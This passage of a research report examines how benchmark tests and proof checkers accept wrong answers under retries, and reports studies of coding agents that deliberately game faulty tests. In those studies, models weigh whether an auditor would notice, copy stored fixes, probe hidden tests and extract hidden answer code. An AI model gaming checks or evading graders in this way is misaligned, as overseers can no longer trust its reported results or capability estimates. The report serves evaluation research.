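Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark, had an AI model judge agents' patches for 30 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks. VentureBeat reports that SWE-bench Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. Datacurve has an interest in finding faults, but its figure for false rejections is close to what OpenAI's audit would suggest.

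Tests that reject correct patches are concentrated in particular tasks, and a retry loop keeps returning to the tasks it hasn't passed, so later passes are more likely to be wrong. If the tests instead rejected 24% of correct patches on every task, precision would fall only from 92% to 90% with half of the patches correct. Now suppose the tests accept every correct solution on three-quarters of tasks and none on the rest, with p and f as in the table at the start. Then 3% of passes are wrong on the first attempt, 12% on the fifth and 88% on the eleventh. Few tasks pass as late as the eleventh attempt, and most of those that do have broken tests, because the loop has already passed nearly all the tasks with sound ones.

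The best reported pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, higher than a model could reach by solving only the tasks without these faults. Some of the extra passes may be lucky guesses or remembered fixes. The Decoder also reports that some models copied the right solution from the project's stored history. A copied fix would satisfy a programmer who only wanted the bug fixed, but it doesn't show that the model can write the fix itself, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure.

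SWE-bench hides its tests, so an agent usually can't write code to fit a faulty one, and faulty tests mainly cause correct solutions to fail. If a developer lets an agent see similarly strict tests while it works, the agent is in the same position as the agents in *ImpossibleBench*.

#### Repairing the tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, and frontier systems now solve almost all the remaining tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a separate revision of 102 tasks, in which overly narrow tests were the reason for 75 of the changes.

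*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. In the audit, a false rejection counts as proven only when the tests reject an actual alternative fix, though an AI model still judges whether that fix is reasonable. Repairs usually add the missing requirement to the task description rather than change the tests. This is difficult to do without giving away the answer, and only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the final checks.

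### Evidence that agents game tests deliberately

A passing program often doesn't show whether the agent wrote it just to pass the tests or honestly attempted the task. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, an agent had to stop Django from using an outdated database setting, but the altered test still required the outdated value. Claude Opus 4.1 kept the old behaviour and said this preserved backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model invented this as an excuse or had misunderstood the task. *TestJack* (2026), an AI system that audits benchmark results, is instructed to describe how a program passes and to leave out the motive unless the agent's record states one.

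In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven recent models 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They instructed the models to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model attempted every task six times, under different conditions.

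| Model | Episodes with cheating | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Two AI judges read the reasoning in the 467 episodes with cheating. They agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict in 97% of them, called its own approach a hack or cheating in 34%, and considered whether a grader or auditor would notice in 35%. Selection doesn't explain these statements, because it can favour a program that happens to fit a faulty test but can't make the model write beforehand that it knows the test is wrong and will satisfy it anyway.

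An agent can choose to pass a faulty test without trying to deceive the user. Kimi K3 usually explained what it had done and asked for the test to be corrected. The instructions also gave agents a reason to put the tests first, since they made acceptance depend on passing. When Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the models cheated in 280 episodes. Much of the cheating may therefore have been a way of resolving unclear instructions. *EvilGenie* (2025), an earlier benchmark, also found far more gaming on ambiguous problems than on unambiguous ones, although it had only nine ambiguous problems.

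A prompt that described repeated failure and criticism raised the rate of cheating from 68% to 86% among the three models that cheated in the main experiment. This is relevant to retry loops, which repeatedly tell an agent that it has failed. But the effect comes from an exploratory analysis. The planned test combined this prompt with a threat of shutdown, which had no effect, and the combined result wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

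#### What agents know about acceptance

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether telling agents how their code would be checked affected cheating. The agents used GPT-5.6 Luna on tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The sentence didn't change the tests or how they selected programs, so the difference had to come from what the agents wrote. The two groups weren't perfectly matched, though, because agents given the sentence worked alone, while the others belonged to teams and had an empty record of their teammates' work.

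Other experiments by Vaid suggest how gaming could spread through a guided loop that shows a model its past successes. When agents were shown a cheat that the tests had accepted and told it was their own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 (86%) cheated. In a separate experiment with the same model, 44% cheated without seeing an accepted cheat. Seeing the cheat may suggest to agents that it is allowed, or simply show them how to do it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying, but only from 96% to 68%.

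#### How gaming changes a capability estimate

Models can game checks deliberately even when a task has a legitimate solution. METR (2026) found this when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case the model used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

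METR summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

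The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Even the lowest is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and that estimate's interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Counting cheating as failure may also underestimate those abilities, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there.

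Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI attributes the model's misbehaviour in general to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively. METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

### Separating selection from intent

These studies show that agents often write different code because of what they know about a test, but none fully separates that effect from selection. A controlled comparison would keep the model, tasks, tests that decide acceptance and number of attempts the same. It would also judge every output, including those the loop discards, by the same stronger standard.

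The comparison would then vary the information given to the model. In the first condition, the prompt would contain only the written task and every attempt would start afresh, so any concentration of check-gaming among the accepted programs would come from selection. In the second, the prompt would also include the tests and say that passing them ends the loop, again with fresh attempts. Selection can't change what the model writes on a fresh attempt, so if more of the unfiltered outputs game the tests than in the first condition, the added information must be responsible. A third condition would add the results of earlier failures, to measure the effect of feedback.

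More gaming in the second condition might occur because a model reads a test as a clarification of the task, so it would not by itself prove intent. To check for this, some agents could be given the same tests but told that a separate, hidden set decides whether their code is accepted. A model that treats the visible tests as part of the specification should write much the same code either way, whereas one that games them in order to pass should game them less often when the hidden set decides. Running every condition on both the original and the altered version of each task would also show how much of the gaming depends on the tests rejecting correct work.

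## Open mathematics problems attempted in bulk

Every check discussed so far accepts some wrong outputs. The exception Stroebl and colleagues gave was a proof checker, which has a false-acceptance rate of zero. A retry loop that uses a proof checker should return only correct proofs, however many attempts it makes, so mathematics is a good place to test whether a perfect check removes the problem. Developers also now run AI systems on hundreds of unsolved problems at a time and report the ones that come back solved, which means they select among problems as well as among attempts.

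### What a proof checker guarantees

All the formal proofs in this section use Lean, a programming language for mathematics with a built-in proof checker. Someone states a theorem in Lean, usually with definitions from a shared library called Mathlib, and a person or an AI system writes a proof. A program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few standard axioms. If the kernel works properly and accepts the proof, the formal statement holds, and nobody has to read the proof to confirm this.

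The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician meant. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, maintained by Google DeepMind, and shows some of the errors people have found in it. One definition was supposed to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. It required an odd coefficient for every power of the variable, but in Lean the coefficients above a polynomial's degree are zero, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been trivially true.

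Errors in translating problems into Lean also affect benchmark scores. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reviews a well-known set of competition problems and finds Lean versions that leave out part of the question, add a helpful assumption, or cover only non-negative numbers instead of all real numbers. A model that proves one of these easier versions gets full credit, and its output games the check even if the proof is flawless.

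### Aletheia and the 700 Erdős problems

A website run by Thomas Bloom lists more than 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and an AI verifier checks them.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the verifier marked 212 of the 700 answers as potentially correct. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, narrowed the 212 to 27, which specialists then examined closely. The team reached a definite verdict on 200 answers.

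| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The other 12 were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended.

Most of the misdirected answers came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. Nobody had given Aletheia the conventions listed on Bloom's site, so it often used the wrong meaning, which made many of the problems trivial. In other cases the site or Erdős had left something out. The site had copied Problem 75, about infinite graphs, accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but he had misstated it there and stated it correctly in two others. Aletheia correctly solved the misstated problem, which wasn't trivial, and the team learned that it was the wrong problem only by consulting outside experts.

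The human verdicts weren't perfectly reliable either. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because the answer called an important step "standard" without proving it. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the paper uses an answer from a later run.

Of the 13 intended problems that were answered, nine turned out to have solutions in the literature already. The other four solutions seem to be new, though the team's experts thought none would make a research paper on its own. The count of new solutions was once as high as nine but fell as people found earlier work. One problem had been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, apparently by people who didn't know Erdős had asked the question. Bulk attempts will tend to solve problems like these, since a problem that is open only because nobody noticed the answer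 is usually easier than one that specialists have failed to solve.

### Why precision is so low on hard problems

The problems, rather than the verifier, account for much of the low precision of 6.5%. Feng and colleagues don't give grades for the 488 answers that the verifier rejected. If all of those were wrong, the verifier accepted 137 of 625 wrong answers, a false-acceptance rate of 22%. The rate was higher if any of them were right.

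Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and 22% of wrong ones. The table shows how its precision depends on the share of answers that are correct before checking.

| Correct before checking | Correct among accepted answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 82% |
| 9% | 31% |
| 2% | 8% |

This verifier would be useful on an exam where the model gets half the questions right. The second row is close to Aletheia's results if any technically correct answer counts. The third row roughly matches them if only answers to the intended problem count, though the real precision was a little lower because the verifier also accepted answers to misread problems. When nearly every problem is too hard for the system, even a modest false-acceptance rate lets through more wrong answers than there are correct ones to find. A list of open problems is in this situation from the start, and retries on coding benchmarks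 move towards it as the easy tasks drop out.

A second attempt at each of the 488 rejected problems would probably lower precision. At the same error rate, the verifier would accept about 100 more wrong answers, but few new correct ones if the first attempts had already solved the easiest problems.

### A mis-stated problem solved in Lean

Lean would have rejected the 137 flawed answers, but it could have accepted the other 50 if someone had formalised the problems as Aletheia interpreted them. Something similar had already happened with Erdős problem 124.

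In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, an AI prover made by Harmonic, on Erdős Problem 124 and got a complete Lean proof. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on a Lean forum whether the result was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first needed to confirm that the statement was correct. The statement Aristotle proved wasn't the problem Erdős had intended. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had omitted a key condition. Without that condition, the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known test for whether sums of terms from a sequence cover every whole number, and Aristotle found this within hours.

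The error was in Erdős's own writing, not in the translation into Lean. Google DeepMind's Lean version initially contained an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Alexeev believed he had proved something at least as strong as the problem on Bloom's site. The kernel can't check any of the steps by which a problem passes from a mathematician's mind to a paper, then to a website and then to Lean.

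### How bulk attempts select mis-stated problems

Aristotle could end up proving a faulty problem without looking for one. Suppose a prover tries 1,000 formal statements, 30 of which are accidentally misstated in a way that makes them too easy. If it proves half of those 30 and 1% of the rest, it proves 15 faulty statements and about 10 faithful ones. Faulty statements are then only 3% of those tried but about 60% of those proved. The prover takes every statement as written, so selection is enough to explain the difference.

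The earlier limit on how common a flaw can become also applies when counting problems instead of attempts. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, solved nine of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted in Lean, or about one in 39. If 1% of the statements were faulty, they could have accounted for up to 39% of the solutions.

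Repeated attempts can make this better or worse, depending on how the chance of success varies among the faithful statements. The table continues the example under two assumptions about the 970 faithful statements. In both cases, each attempt at one of the 30 easy statements still succeeds half the time.

| Attempts per problem | Mis-stated share of proofs, if each faithful problem has a 1% chance per attempt | Mis-stated share of proofs, if ten faithful problems always succeed and the rest never do |
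|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 60% |
| 10 | 24% | 75% |
| 100 | 5% | 75% |

In the middle column, the prover soon runs out of faulty statements and then keeps solving real ones. In the last column, there are few real statements to solve, and extra attempts only solve faulty ones that the prover missed the first time.

Results from a recent benchmark look more like the last column. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 open conjectures for their difficulty and interest and gave five AI models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. In less systematic tests, some with larger budgets, Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, and three more in only some attempts. It solved none of 56 others in 172 attempts. Bloom picked these problems partly because they looked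 hard, so an ordinary list would probably contain more that a model could solve by retrying.

The best evidence that real provers disproportionately settle mis-stated problems comes from Google DeepMind's collection. Provers regularly try to prove or disprove its statements, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that inspecting the results by hand "primarily reveals misformalizations", which are formal statements that don't match the intended ones. An audit of 100 statements from the collection found 14 misformalizations. The comparison is rough, because the audit excluded open problems and the maintainers give no exact share for the provers' results. But if "primarily" means more than half, misformalizations are at least three times as common among the results as in the audited sample.

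Even a sound proof of a sensible statement may not settle the problem it came from. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements AlphaProof Nexus resolved came from seven problems, of which the system had unambiguously resolved four. For a fifth, the answer depended on which kind of density the question refers to. The other two remain open because the system settled only parts of one and a variant of the other.

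### Bugs in the software around the kernel

A proof can also pass without proving the formal statement if the software around the kernel has a fault. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and normally warns about it. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) summarised what Lean users had found in proofs by the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Some proofs used `apply?`, a search command that leaves a `sorry` behind. Together with a jump between types in the proof, this triggered a bug in Lean 4.9.0 that kept Lean from warning about the `sorry`.

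Rute counted at least three affected proofs, one in miniF2F and two among a smaller model's solutions to problems from the Putnam university competition, so the confirmed inflation was small. InfoQ (2025) quotes Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, who suspected that some of the examples were also misformalised. Rute wrote that the model had "learned" the trick. Training that rewards accepted proofs could produce that result without the model representing the bug as a bug, and three proofs are too few to show whether it did.

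Newer evaluations guard against such bugs with a separate program called Comparator, maintained by the organisation that develops Lean. It takes a trusted copy of the statement and an untrusted proof and compiles each in isolation. The submitted theorem and every definition it depends on must be identical to those in the trusted copy, so a prover can't redefine a term to make the theorem trivial. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, and a hidden `sorry` counts as an extra one. The whole proof must also pass the kernel again from scratch. Adamczewski and Bloom still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and its isolation from the rest of the system, but these are the same for every problem, whereas a benchmark that uses a custom program to check each problem depends on every one of those programs being correct.

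### Reviewing statements instead of proofs

Formal checking is still much better than a verifier that reads prose. If Lean had removed Aletheia's 137 flawed answers and passed the other 63, precision would have risen from 6.5% to 21%. A reviewer who then caught every misread problem would have raised it to 100%. But some of the correct answers might not have been translated into Lean, because little of the research literature exists in a form that Lean can use. Neither step would have shown that nine of the 13 problems already had solutions.

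Reviewing a statement is also much less work than checking a long proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised a paper on problem 1051, which divided Aletheia's graders, as a Lean proof with 111 parts. The target theorems were in a separate file, so a reader who trusts Lean needs to check only that file and the definitions it uses. For problem 367, Alexeev had Aristotle complete the Lean proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. The whole formalisation took two to three hours.

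Even short statements can be hard to formalise correctly. The maintainers of Google DeepMind's collection have fixed 291 misformalisations. Nearly half misrepresented the original text, such as by dropping a condition, and another third came from overlooking how Lean treats numbers and operations. In the audit of 100 statements, seven of the 14 faults were slight changes that left the problem at least as hard as the original, four made the statement impossible to prove, and three made it weaker than intended. Only those three could let a prover get credit for proving less than the original problem asks. The maintainers regard 14 as a lower bound, and the rate may be higher for open problems, since nobody has yet written the proof that would expose a mistake.

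People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to the collection. Contributors are also encouraged to prove small test theorems about any new definition. A test that some ordinary polynomial has odd coefficients would have caught the faulty definition described earlier. When a system solves an open conjecture, the maintainers recheck the statement, which takes little work because few open conjectures get solved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that an AI system had written, and the other 50 came from Google DeepMind's collection.

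AI systems also do some of the reviewing. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) used AI agents to write and review its Lean statements. It dropped Vaught's conjecture, a problem in logic, during review because the formal version followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms can't settle. But *AI4SLT* (2026), on formalising the theory of machine learning, reports three false targets that survived several rounds of an AI agent's own review until a person found counterexamples. The agent's repeated failure to prove those targets was at least a warning, but a target that is too weak gives no such warning because the proof succeeds.

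Fixing the statement before anyone has a proof helps prevent people from adjusting it to fit. When OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, its Lean version used the statement already in Google DeepMind's collection, with only minor changes such as notation and labels. This protects the formal theorem but not a prose proof published alongside it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points out that if an AI system changed "odd" to "prime" while translating a sentence into Lean, the result would still compile.

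Because provers tend to find mis-stated problems, they can also help with review. The collection's maintainers run AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind prover, on new submissions because a quick proof or disproof of a supposedly open problem often means the statement is wrong. This works best for faults that make a problem easy. The faulty version of problem 75 was still hard enough that its solution looked like a real result, and a prover that couldn't solve it would not have exposed the fault.
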